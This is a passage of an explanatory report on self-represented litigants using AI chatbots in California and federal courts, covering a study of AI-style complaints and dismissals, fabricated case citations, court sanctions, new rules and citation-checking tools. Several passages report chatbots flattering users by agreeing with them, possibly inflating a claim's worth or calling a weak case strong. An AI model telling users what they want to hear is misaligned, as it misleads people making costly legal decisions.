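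This is one case, and the plaintiff never fully confirmed where the number came from. Goddard would also have had no reason to ask where a sensible demand came from, even if a chatbot had suggested it. Still, an inflated figure can be expensive. If a chatbot convinced the tenant that her claim was worth $60,000, she would have to file an unlimited civil case, which costs $435 to file instead of $370, and she might turn down a $12,000 offer that she should have taken.

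Chatbots may encourage this because they tend to agree with their users. A lawyer deciding whether to take a case has a reason to point out its weaknesses. A chatbot that has read only the tenant's side may tell her that her case is strong. Murphy's test could not detect this problem, because Murphy supplied the damages for each case.

### How AI-style complaints fared in federal court

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, director of the Miami Law & AI Lab, tracks complaints to the end of their cases. Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs from CourtListener and linked 97% of them to official court records. The complaints date from fiscal 2018 to 2025 and fall into two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The two categories make up about 37% of federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions.

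Cohen-Sasson could not see who had used AI, so the study relies on three measures of style:

- **Sentence length.** AI models tend to write sentences of more even length than people do.
- **Marker words.** Some words are much more common in AI writing than in human writing.
- **Variety of vocabulary.** AI text tends to repeat words less. A computer counts the different words in a short stretch of text, such as 50 words, moves along one word at a time, and averages the results.

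Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on each measure and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. For example, a complaint in the 90th percentile for even sentences, the 80th for marker words and the 60th for vocabulary averages 77, so it would be flagged.

Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate of flagged complaints from the later one. The net rate was 13.9% for complaints written without a court template and 4.3% for form complaints.

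Anything that grew steadily over those years would have risen almost in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, as the rate of flags did. The way the three features cluster is better evidence of AI drafting. If they were unrelated, about 1.6% of complaints would be in the top quarter on all three (¼ × ¼ × ¼). Before ChatGPT, 2.1% were, not much above chance. Afterwards 8.3% were, 2.6 times what chance would produce at the new, higher rates of each feature. A single cause of all three, such as a chatbot, would produce this pattern.

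The main comparison covers only complaints from after ChatGPT's release that didn't use a template:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Filing fee waived | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Dismissed (ended cases) | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Over before the defendant answered (ended cases) | 47.8% | 39.0% |
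| Judgments won by the plaintiff | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

At the median rates, a flagged complaint of 3,000 words would contain 18 citations to statutes, regulations or court decisions, and an unflagged one would contain 13. Cohen-Sasson didn't check whether the citations were correct, so the higher count isn't evidence that the flagged complaints are better. Among form complaints, the flagged ones had fewer citations than the unflagged ones.

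The dismissal figures cover 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases that had ended. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 percentage points. Dismissals here exclude settlements and cases the plaintiff dropped.

Nearly the whole gap comes from early dismissals. Judges dismissed about 37% of flagged cases before the defendant answered, compared with 29% of unflagged ones (calculated by combining the published percentages). Later dismissals accounted for 24% of flagged cases and 25% of unflagged ones. Federal judges typically check whether they have jurisdiction and rule on motions to dismiss at the early stage. Complaints with AI-style text that get past that stage seem to do no worse than others. Clearer writing might contribute to the early dismissals if it lets judges see more quickly that a claim has no legal basis.

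The win rates are too uncertain to support any conclusion. One more win would have raised the flagged group's rate from 6.4% (three wins) to 8.5% (four), slightly above the other group's. The 6.4% is the plaintiffs' share of the judgments that clearly favored one side, and most cases end without such a judgment. Law360 wrongly describes it as the rate at which plaintiffs won lawsuits filed using AI. Three wins is less than 1% of all 406 ended cases, which agrees with Shah and Levy's finding that self-represented litigants almost never win outright.

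### Does AI make a complaint more likely to fail?

The plaintiffs who used AI may have had weaker cases to begin with, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made any given complaint worse. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 that AI removes two filters. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that some people with weak claims gave up, and those who consulted a lawyer might hear that they had no case. With AI, they can get a draft in minutes without consulting a lawyer.

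Selection of this kind could hide a real benefit. Suppose that judges dismiss 40% of strong claims and 80% of weak ones when people write their own complaints, and that AI cuts both rates by five percentage points. Suppose also that most AI users have weak claims and most other plaintiffs have strong ones:

| | Strong claims | Weak claims | All dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 complaints without AI | 660, of which 264 dismissed | 340, of which 272 dismissed | 53.6% |
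| 1,000 complaints with AI | 340, of which 119 dismissed | 660, of which 495 dismissed | 61.4% |

These invented numbers almost exactly reproduce the gap that Cohen-Sasson found, even though AI helps every plaintiff in the example. But they require a large difference in claim strength between the two groups, and nobody has measured the strength of the real claims.

#### Pending cases

About a quarter of the linked complaints filed after ChatGPT's release were still pending, and Cohen-Sasson could only count outcomes in cases that had ended. Dismissals often come early, while settlements and trials take longer, so dismissals are overrepresented among recent cases that have ended. Because AI use was rising throughout the period, flagged complaints are more recent on average, and their dismissal rate looks higher than it will be once all the cases have ended.

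In a hypothetical example, half of all complaints eventually end in dismissal, with or without AI. All the older cases have ended. Out of every 100 recent ones, judges have dismissed 40, another 20 have ended in other ways, and 40 are pending. If half of the flagged complaints and only a fifth of the unflagged ones are recent, the dismissal rates among ended cases are 56% and 52%, respectively. Timing alone produces this four-point gap, which is about half the size of the observed gap.

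If timing were the only explanation, though, early settlements and withdrawals should also be more common in the flagged group. By the same calculation from the published percentages, about 10% of ended cases in each group finished before an answer without being dismissed. This is weak evidence that something besides timing is involved. Comparing only complaints filed in the same few months would be a better check.

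#### What the flag misses

The flag detects a style of writing rather than AI use itself, so it usually misses plaintiffs who only used a chatbot for research or who thoroughly rewrote its draft. People who filed whatever the chatbot produced are probably overrepresented in the flagged group, and the group's results may reflect careless use more than the effects of AI.

The flagged group also includes people who write that way without AI. These mistakes probably make the gap in dismissal rates look smaller than it is. If three in ten flagged plaintiffs had not used AI, and judges dismissed their cases at the unflagged rate of 53.6%, the rate for the real AI users would be about 64%, not the 61.1% measured for the whole flagged group.

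Some of the gap in dismissal rates may reflect where people sued. Flags were most common in the Tenth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes Braswell's in Colorado (33.3%), and least common in the Ninth, which includes California (14.9%). The comparison doesn't adjust for location, so it could be skewed if judges in the Tenth Circuit dismiss more cases of every kind.

#### Form without substance

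AI could still be partly to blame. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are good at making a complaint look legal but less good at including the specific facts that federal judges require to make a claim plausible. Suppose an employee believes that her manager fired her because of her race. A chatbot can easily add the right statute and three paragraphs on the purpose of civil rights law. But her complaint needs to describe what the manager said and did, and how he treated other employees in the same position. If she doesn't think to mention these facts and the chatbot doesn't ask, she may file a complaint that looks finished but lacks the facts a judge needs.

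Joshua Levy also told Kim that a lawsuit involves more than drafting text. Even with a perfect complaint, a plaintiff would still have to gather her evidence and negotiate.

Some people do well with AI. Nan Zhong, the engineering manager who sued four universities over his son's rejection, told Law360 that AI had helped him win several procedural victories. In August 2026 he partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. He says he went well beyond drafting complaints, using AI to digest hundreds of pages of briefs and find errors in the other side's papers. He is also an unusually technical user, and his cases are not over.

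The federal results are a poor guide to how the tenant would do with a current model. The complaints date from September 2025 or earlier, so no one could have used a 2026 model to write them. They also concern federal claims, and federal rules for complaints differ from California's. But if AI had made complaints much more successful, these cases should show some sign of it, unless AI users' claims were far weaker than other people's. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford HAI fellow who cautioned that AI use alone doesn't indicate quality, told reporters that if AI helps people write legal documents but not win, they will "need to adjust their expectations".

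### Are the people using AI poor?

In the federal courts, AI users seem to be about as likely to be poor as other self-represented plaintiffs, using fee waivers as a rough measure. A plaintiff can ask to file without paying in advance by declaring under penalty of perjury that she can't afford it. The fee-waiver rates were 27.3% for flagged complaints and 24.4% for unflagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

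The share of self-represented federal plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. The average number of self-represented filings rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so filings with a waiver still rose by 31%, from about 1,760 to 2,310, while filings without one rose by 72%. If AI is behind the growth, it has brought in both poorer people and people who could pay the fee, but more of the latter.

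The waiver figures show that AI users are not mainly the very poorest plaintiffs, but not that they could have hired a lawyer. Someone who can pay the $405 federal filing fee counts in these figures as able to afford to sue, even if she is nowhere near able to spend $16,000 on legal help.

Flagged complaints were also more likely than unflagged ones to come from people whose names had not appeared in the sample before. This is evidence against a few habitual litigants producing most of the AI-style complaints, although a person new to the sample may have sued elsewhere. Judging by first names, the flagged group may include slightly more women, but the difference is borderline statistically significant.

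### More cases can mean more winners

Even if AI doesn't improve anyone's chances, more people may win. The number of winners is simply:

winners = cases filed × share that win

If 1% of self-represented plaintiffs win, 4,152 filings a quarter would produce about 42 winners and 6,423 would produce about 64. At the higher number of filings, the win rate could fall by about 35%, from 1% to 0.65%, without reducing the original number of winners. The same applies to settlements, which Shah and Levy found to be far more common than wins.

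This calculation overstates the benefit if some of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer and had a better chance. It also leaves out the roughly 2,250 additional plaintiffs in the example who don't win, compared with 22 who do. Some settle, but many spend months on a case and get nothing, and the people they sue usually have to pay lawyers. Cohen-Sasson argues that a person whose case fails may still value having been heard. That is probably true of some plaintiffs, but those whose cases end before the defendant answers may not feel heard.

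## How often do filings cite invented cases, and what do courts do about it?

Nobody knows what share of filings cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 2,000 court decisions on AI-fabricated material by November 2026, most of them involving people without lawyers. Judges usually only warn self-represented litigants. But California appeals courts hold them to the same standard as lawyers, and in August 2026 one court ordered a couple to pay the other side's legal fees.

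### How a model invents a case

A citation to an American court decision follows a fixed pattern of the parties' names, the year, and the volume and page of the book series that contains the decision. In a recent California appeal, a father without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case in a form that followed this pattern, "Marriage of Mendlowitz (2019) 40 Cal.App.5th 990".

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from patterns in its training text. Fake quotations and cases are predictions that resemble real ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on lawyers' use of AI. A model trained on thousands of family law citations can produce a surname, a year and a volume number that fit together even though the case doesn't exist. Citations to famous cases are probably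 more reliable, because they appear so often in the training text. A chatbot that searches a database of decisions before it answers can copy a real citation, but it may still misstate what the judges decided.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors that turn up in court filings into five types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
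| The name and the page belong to different cases | A model gave a page number for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* is on that page |
| The page is wrong | The passage is on page 514, and the brief cites page 511 |
| The quotation is false | The judges wrote "falls within those carve-outs", and the brief has "resides within those exclusions" |
| The case does not support the point | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a real defamation case for a rule that the decision does not discuss |

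Anyone can find the first error in a minute by looking up the case, but finding the last requires reading and understanding the decision.

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that filings can also cite real cases that a later court has overturned. In tests Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. These mistakes can hurt a litigant as much as citing a fake case, but they look like ordinary legal writing.

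#### Do newer models invent fewer cases?

Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. Early versions of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. In Murphy's test, GPT-5.1 invented a similar share, 5.6%. Each of the eight models was once the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without lawyers were most likely to use them. Neither test included models from late 2026.

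Even a low rate adds up over a whole brief. The tenant's complaint needs no cases, but suppose that she has a chatbot write her opposition to the landlord's demurrer and it cites ten. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being invented, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one invented case = 1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 49%

At GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%, the chance would be about 12%. The real chance is probably somewhat lower at both rates, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

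### What Charlotin's database counts

Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 decisions in Charlotin's database as of October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. The rest mostly concern experts, judges and others.

The self-represented share is therefore 59%, almost the same as the 58% of October 2025. The number of decisions has grown much faster. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* counted 712 worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. By late May 2026 the count was 1,522. American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Some of the growth in the total may come from better tracking, because other people now send decisions to Charlotin.

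California has more recorded errors than any other state, according to Note's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, and the top five states together account for about 40%, so California must have at least 8%. If the same shares hold in Charlotin's database, at least 120 of its American decisions are from California. This estimate doesn't show how many of them involve people without lawyers.

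#### Why the database gives no error rate

The tenant would want to know how often AI-assisted filings contain an invented case:

error rate = AI-assisted filings with an invented case ÷ all AI-assisted filings

Charlotin's database doesn't show how many filings cite invented cases, and nobody has counted how many filings people write with AI. A filing appears in the database only if someone checks the citation, the judge writes about the problem, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The database therefore misses filings when the parties settle first or the judge ignores a bad citation without comment.

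Very different error rates could produce the same 885 entries, as two hypothetical scenarios show. If self-represented Americans had made 20,000 AI-assisted filings and judges had caught every fake, the rate would be 4.4%. If they had made 500,000 and judges had caught one fake in ten, it would be 1.8%. The true rate could be well outside this range.

For the same reason, the 59% doesn't prove that self-represented litigants are more careless than lawyers. They may use AI more, check its output less, or both. Judges and opposing lawyers may also look more closely at a brief by someone who obviously isn't a lawyer.

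#### Which lawyers get caught?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind 114 American cases that were in the database by October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

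These figures aren't rates either. A large firm may use AI just as much but have a junior lawyer who catches the errors before filing. Still, someone like the tenant would usually go to a small plaintiff's-side firm for help, so hiring a lawyer would not have fully protected her from invented cases. Paying for a specialized tool doesn't fully protect against them either. In Vaquill AI's more recent count, 117 of the cases involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involve a product sold to lawyers.

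### Warnings, fines and lost briefs

Most self-represented litigants in the database paid nothing. It includes 24 American decisions on them dated from May 19 to 29, 2026. In 13 of these the judge issued a warning or an admonishment, and another five list no consequence at all. Two litigants had to pay, one $100 and the other $1,000. In the remaining four, the court:

- struck part of a brief
- treated a citation as unverified
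- ordered a litigant to add a certification to every future filing
- barred a litigant from filing anything except through a lawyer.

Lawyers faced more serious consequences. In 4 of the 19 American decisions involving lawyers from the same days, the court publicly reprimanded the lawyer or made a referral to the bar. One of those four lawyers also had to pay $22,749. Across the whole database, Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 American decisions involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204.38. These figures combine fines with awards of the other side's legal fees.

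#### Self-represented litigants in California

California courts have become stricter. In April 2025, an appeals court declined to penalize a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases, but warned that others "may not be so fortunate", according to SoCal Appellate's *No AI sanctions here* (2025).

The leading decision is now the California Court of Appeal's *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), a child support case from San Mateo County, which borders both Santa Clara and San Francisco. Thomas Panas, the father who cited the nonexistent *Mendlowitz*, used an AI tool to write his brief. The brief cited at least one other nonexistent case, attributed false quotations to real cases, and cited other real cases on topics they don't discuss. Panas said he had not knowingly given the court false information. The judges replied that he didn't know because he hadn't checked. Everyone who files a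 brief in that court has a duty to check it, with or without a lawyer.

The court disregarded his entire brief and reversed the order he was defending. He might well have lost anyway, because the state's child support agency agreed with his ex-wife that the trial judge had wrongly left his bonuses out of the calculation. The judges did not fine him because he had admitted the error and a fine would not have been in the children's interest. But they published this part of the opinion to warn other self-represented litigants, and added that they could impose fines in future.

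Five months later, another appeal court ordered a married couple who had lost to a bank to pay the bank's attorney fees for the appeal and left the trial court to set the amount, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). According to Cal Attorneys Fees' *Appeal Sanctions*, they too had admitted the errors and apologized, but they contradicted themselves at the hearing. An order like this can cost far more than a typical fine, since a week of a lawyer's work can cost as much as the tenant's whole claim.

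#### Lawyers in California

The California Court of Appeal issued the state's first published opinion on fabricated citations in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). A lawyer had used ChatGPT for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000, referred him to the State Bar and ordered him to send the opinion to his client, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025).

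A lawyer for the insurer State Farm paid much less. Lawyers for a former Los Angeles homeowner discovered invented cases in State Farm's filings, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports seven fake citations across eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool said she had thought it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and checked its own citations, but neither was true. The judge ordered her to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required the court to notify the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The judge almost certainly chose that figure to punish her without automatically putting her license at risk.

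Courts tend to be harsher when people are evasive. Cal Attorneys Fees reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 in a dispute over a couple's dog, and that the fine was higher than in some earlier cases because she had not been forthcoming. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had accepted responsibility. If the tenant discovers a fake case in her own brief, she should therefore tell the court and the landlord's lawyer immediately.

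She should also check the landlord's citations. In the dog case, one side's lawyer cited two nonexistent cases. The other side's lawyer didn't notice and submitted a draft order that cited them, which the judge adopted. The appeals court let the order stand because the lawyer who submitted it had lost the right to object, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). A self-represented litigant who trusts a lawyer's brief could make the same mistake.

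### Which rules apply to whom?

Under section 128.7 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose such as harassment, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports or is likely to support the factual claims. The section doesn't mention who or what wrote the first draft, so a litigant who signs is as responsible for a chatbot's claims as for her own.

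A judge who finds a violation can order a penalty or, if the other side asked for it, payment of that side's costs. But the section limits the sanction to what will deter a repeat violation. If the landlord's lawyer objects to a citation, he must serve his motion for sanctions on the tenant and wait 21 days before filing it. She can withdraw or fix the paper in that time. She also has 21 days if the judge raises the problem. The 21-day period applies only to sanctions under section 128.7, and a judge may still give no weight to a brief that cites fake cases.

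The governor signed SB 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its new duties in court cases apply only to lawyers. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output, keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people can access, and disclose the AI use to the court for every document submitted. The law also bans citations that the responsible lawyer has not personally verified.

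| | Self-represented litigant | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the paper after a reasonable inquiry | Yes | Yes |
| Check every citation | Yes, according to *Sheerer* | Yes, according to *Noland*, and by statute from 2027 |
| Tell the court about AI use | Not under SB 574 | From 2027 |
| Penalties and the other side's costs | Possible | Possible |
| Discipline by the State Bar | No | Possible |

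Further rules for lawyers may follow. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding AI to the rules of professional conduct, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The proposals would change six rules, including those on competence, confidentiality and honesty toward courts. They were "far from final" in May 2026, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

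#### Vexatious litigants

Under section 391 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court can declare someone a vexatious litigant, a penalty aimed mainly at people without lawyers. The grounds include losing at least five lawsuits in seven years while self-represented (not counting small claims), repeatedly trying to reopen a case that is already lost, and repeatedly filing meritless papers while self-represented. The court can then make the person post money as security before continuing a case, or get a judge's permission before starting a new one.

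One brief with invented cases would not meet this test. But the third ground depends on the number of bad filings, and a chatbot makes it easy to write many. Someone who answers every ruling with another AI-drafted motion could meet the test within a single lawsuit.

#### Local rules

Courts can add their own requirements. The Orange County Superior Court's *Appellate Division Administrative Order No. 2601* (August 2026) requires both lawyers and self-represented parties to verify AI-generated content. The court treats any error by the tool as the signer's own and may sanction people who don't check. A superior court's appellate division hears appeals in limited civil cases, so this order would cover the tenant's appeal if she had sued in Orange County. In Santa Clara or San Francisco, she would need to check the court's local rules and any standing order from the judge assigned to her case.

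#### The courts' own use of AI

California's best-known court rule on AI, Rule 10.430, applies to judges and court staff (Judicial Council of California, *Amendment to the California Rules of Court*, 2025). Courts that allow generative AI had to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025, covering its use by staff for any work and by judges for tasks other than deciding cases, according to the ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't bind litigants, but expects it to influence how judges view AI in filings (*California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use*, 2025).

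Under a separate standard, 10.80, judges who use AI to decide cases should verify its output, protect confidential information and consider disclosing AI use in material for the public. An earlier version of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose any reliance on AI in a ruling, but the final law only requires the Judicial Council to revisit the standard. Lawyers will therefore have to disclose AI use in briefs from January, with no equivalent requirement for judges' rulings.

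### Can software catch the errors?

Software is good at catching nonexistent cases but less reliable with other citation errors. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts, to measure this. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors of the five types in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written summaries of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 42 were correct.

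They then asked AI models to find the errors in 390 of the texts. Some models answered from memory. Others worked as agents, which means that they could search the free database CourtListener and the web, read what they found, and decide what to look up next. The researchers used three scores:

precision = real errors flagged ÷ everything flagged

recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

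A checker that flags every citation has perfect recall but poor precision. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 real errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 from memory | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% | 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
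| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 20 |

Of 100 real errors, GPT-5 as an agent would find 84, but the tenant would also have to check 122 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would raise only about 20 false alarms but miss 37 errors. Missing an error is worse for her, because she can check a false alarm in a few minutes but could lose the motion over a fake case that the agent missed.

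Results also depended on the type of error. All but the weakest agent found more than 80% of nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the false quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. For many decisions, only expensive commercial databases have the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved lacked usable text or pages.

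Gaps in CourtListener, the free database, also caused false alarms. Its lookup returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere before deciding, and it wrongly flagged 25.0%. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

Models released since this test would probably do better. But the researchers planted so many errors that about a quarter of the citations were wrong, and in a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and real briefs are much longer.

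#### Free tools

Hicks describes several free citation-checking tools from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. The simplest is Citation Lookup, a web page where the tenant could paste one citation at a time and see which case, if any, it leads to. Software developers can check a whole brief at once with a related service that covers more than 18 million citations. The tenant could also connect CourtListener to her chatbot so that it looks up real cases while it writes.

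None of these tools shows whether a case supports her argument, so she would still have to read the case. She also cannot easily tell whether a later court has overturned it. Commercial databases track this for subscribers, and Free Law Project is still building a free version.

A self-represented litigant could look up ten citations in perhaps ten minutes and read the cases in an evening or two. It is reasonable to expect this of her if she knows she needs to check, but according to Liu and colleagues, courts have found that many self-represented litigants don't realize that AI can invent cases. Checking is easier in Canada, where one free public database has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could say that verifying a case takes only "a simple search".

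### Disclosure, certification or a ban?

Disclosing AI use would do little to help people without lawyers or the judges who read their papers. If about 72% of self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara use AI, a judge learns almost nothing from a note that a brief is AI-assisted, and someone still has to check the citations. Litigants who disclose might also get a more skeptical reading than those who use AI and don't say so. Many people wouldn't know what to disclose, since AI is built into search engines and grammar checkers, including Grammarly, one of the tools in Pfefferkorn's cases.

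Certification is more useful because it addresses the error itself. The filer states that she has looked up every citation, whatever tool she used. Particle News' *California and Connecticut Push New AI Verification Rules* reports that Connecticut is considering a verification rule for both lawyers and self-represented filers. It also cites an analysis that attributed 825 of 1,387 AI-related errors to people without lawyers and 522 to lawyers. A rule that covers only lawyers, like SB 574, would miss most of these errors.

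Some people will sign a certification without checking their citations. Pfefferkorn expects this even of lawyers, and a federal appeals court considered a certification rule for its whole region but decided against it. But laypeople who have never heard of invented cases would learn about them before filing. The warning would work best on the form, next to a link to a free page for looking up cases. If self-represented litigants had no way to check their citations, requiring them to certify would mostly give them another way to get into trouble.

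A ban on AI would be the worst choice for people without lawyers. Courts could not enforce it fairly, because AI detectors wrongly flag some writing done without AI. It would also take away the clearer filings that some judges have welcomed. Very heavy sanctions could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues warn that people without lawyers may give up AI if they face large penalties and have no reliable way to check citations, while lawyers with paid databases go on using it.

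## Can AI do the work of a lawyer for people who cannot afford one?

AI can do much of a lawyer's paperwork in a small civil case, but the litigant still has to run the case and bear the consequences of any bad advice. Many people would have to run their own case even without AI, because free help comes mostly from court staff, who are not allowed to give legal advice, and from legal aid groups with too few lawyers.

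In a survey by the legal software company Clio, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer (cited in Davies, 2026, *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*).

### A lawyer's tasks in a small case

If the tenant in San Jose had a lawyer for her $16,000 claim, writing the complaint would be a small part of the lawyer's work.

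| Task | What a chatbot can do | What the tenant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether to sue | Explain the law and each side's likely arguments | Mention the facts that hurt her |
| Choose claims and defendants | Suggest causes of action | Find out who legally owns the building |
| Meet deadlines | List the usual ones | Confirm them and file on time |
| Gather evidence | Sort and summarize messages and bills | Obtain them, and find witnesses |
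| Draft papers | Write nearly all of the text | Check every fact and citation |
| Negotiate | Draft offers and rehearse a call | Decide what to accept |
| Speak in court | Help her practice | Everything at the hearing |
| Collect the money | Explain the procedure and forms | Find the landlord's bank account or wages |

A chatbot will answer some questions that court staff refuse to answer. San Francisco Superior Court's *Legal Advice Guidelines* bar staff from telling people whether to bring a case or what words to use in their papers. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is particularly risky with such questions. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, collected 77 people's real conversations with chatbots about legal problems and found that some users wanted the chatbot to confirm their own view of the dispute. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* cites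 evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes. The tenant could partly guard against this by asking for the landlord's best arguments instead of her own.

Missing facts can make legal advice wrong, just as they can weaken a complaint. Davies, a practicing lawyer, gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot might direct her to the right paragraph without asking whether she had accepted the delay by email.

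General chatbots are weak on deadlines because these depend on the state, the type of case and its stage. Butler (2026) argues in *When courts meet GenAI* that courts therefore can't simply sort AI uses into safe and risky ones. Tools for lawyers make mistakes too. Davies cites a study in which three specialized research tools gave wrong or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of test questions, though newer versions may do better.

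AI may be more useful for going through evidence. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defense, which provides lawyers for criminal defendants who can't pay. The interviewees saw the most potential in reviewing large volumes of digital records, less in legal research and talking with clients, and least in courtroom work and strategy. The tenant has much less to review, perhaps two years of text messages and a folder of receipts. A chatbot could still put them in date order and point out that she has no photograph of the ruined sofa, but it can't persuade the neighbor who saw the leak to testify.

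People seem most willing to do without a lawyer for drafting. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation in federal courts rose most in the kinds of suits that require a lot of drafting.

In negotiations, a chatbot can help with the wording more reliably than with the price. JUSTICE's participants used chatbots to write complaint letters, refund requests and formal warnings, and one asked for a phone script for dealing with a bailiff. A chatbot could easily write the tenant a firm, polite letter demanding her deposit. But whether she should accept $9,000 depends on how the local court treats such claims and how badly the landlord wants to avoid a trial, and a chatbot has little information about either.

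At a hearing, the tenant would probably have to manage without a chatbot. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that a federal judge recently caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions during a hearing, and barred lawyers from doing so in her court. That order concerns lawyers, but the tenant shouldn't expect a judge to let her read answers off her phone.

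### Free help in the two counties

The tenant's court offers her little help with an ordinary lawsuit. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Self-Help Center/Family Law Facilitator's Office* lists help with family law, restraining orders, guardianship, conservatorship, name changes and landlord-tenant cases. Its housing services are for evictions, so they probably wouldn't cover her suit for the deposit and furniture. In the cases the center covers, staff explain procedure and review completed forms, but they don't give legal advice or prepare people for trial. The phone line is open 15 hours a week and has no voicemail. The center sees people in person only for emergencies.

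San Francisco Superior Court's equivalent, the *ACCESS Center* (2025), helps with family matters, residential evictions, small claims and other cases, and hands out a limited number of tickets for in-person help three mornings a week. Both centers may also help the other side, and neither keeps conversations confidential.

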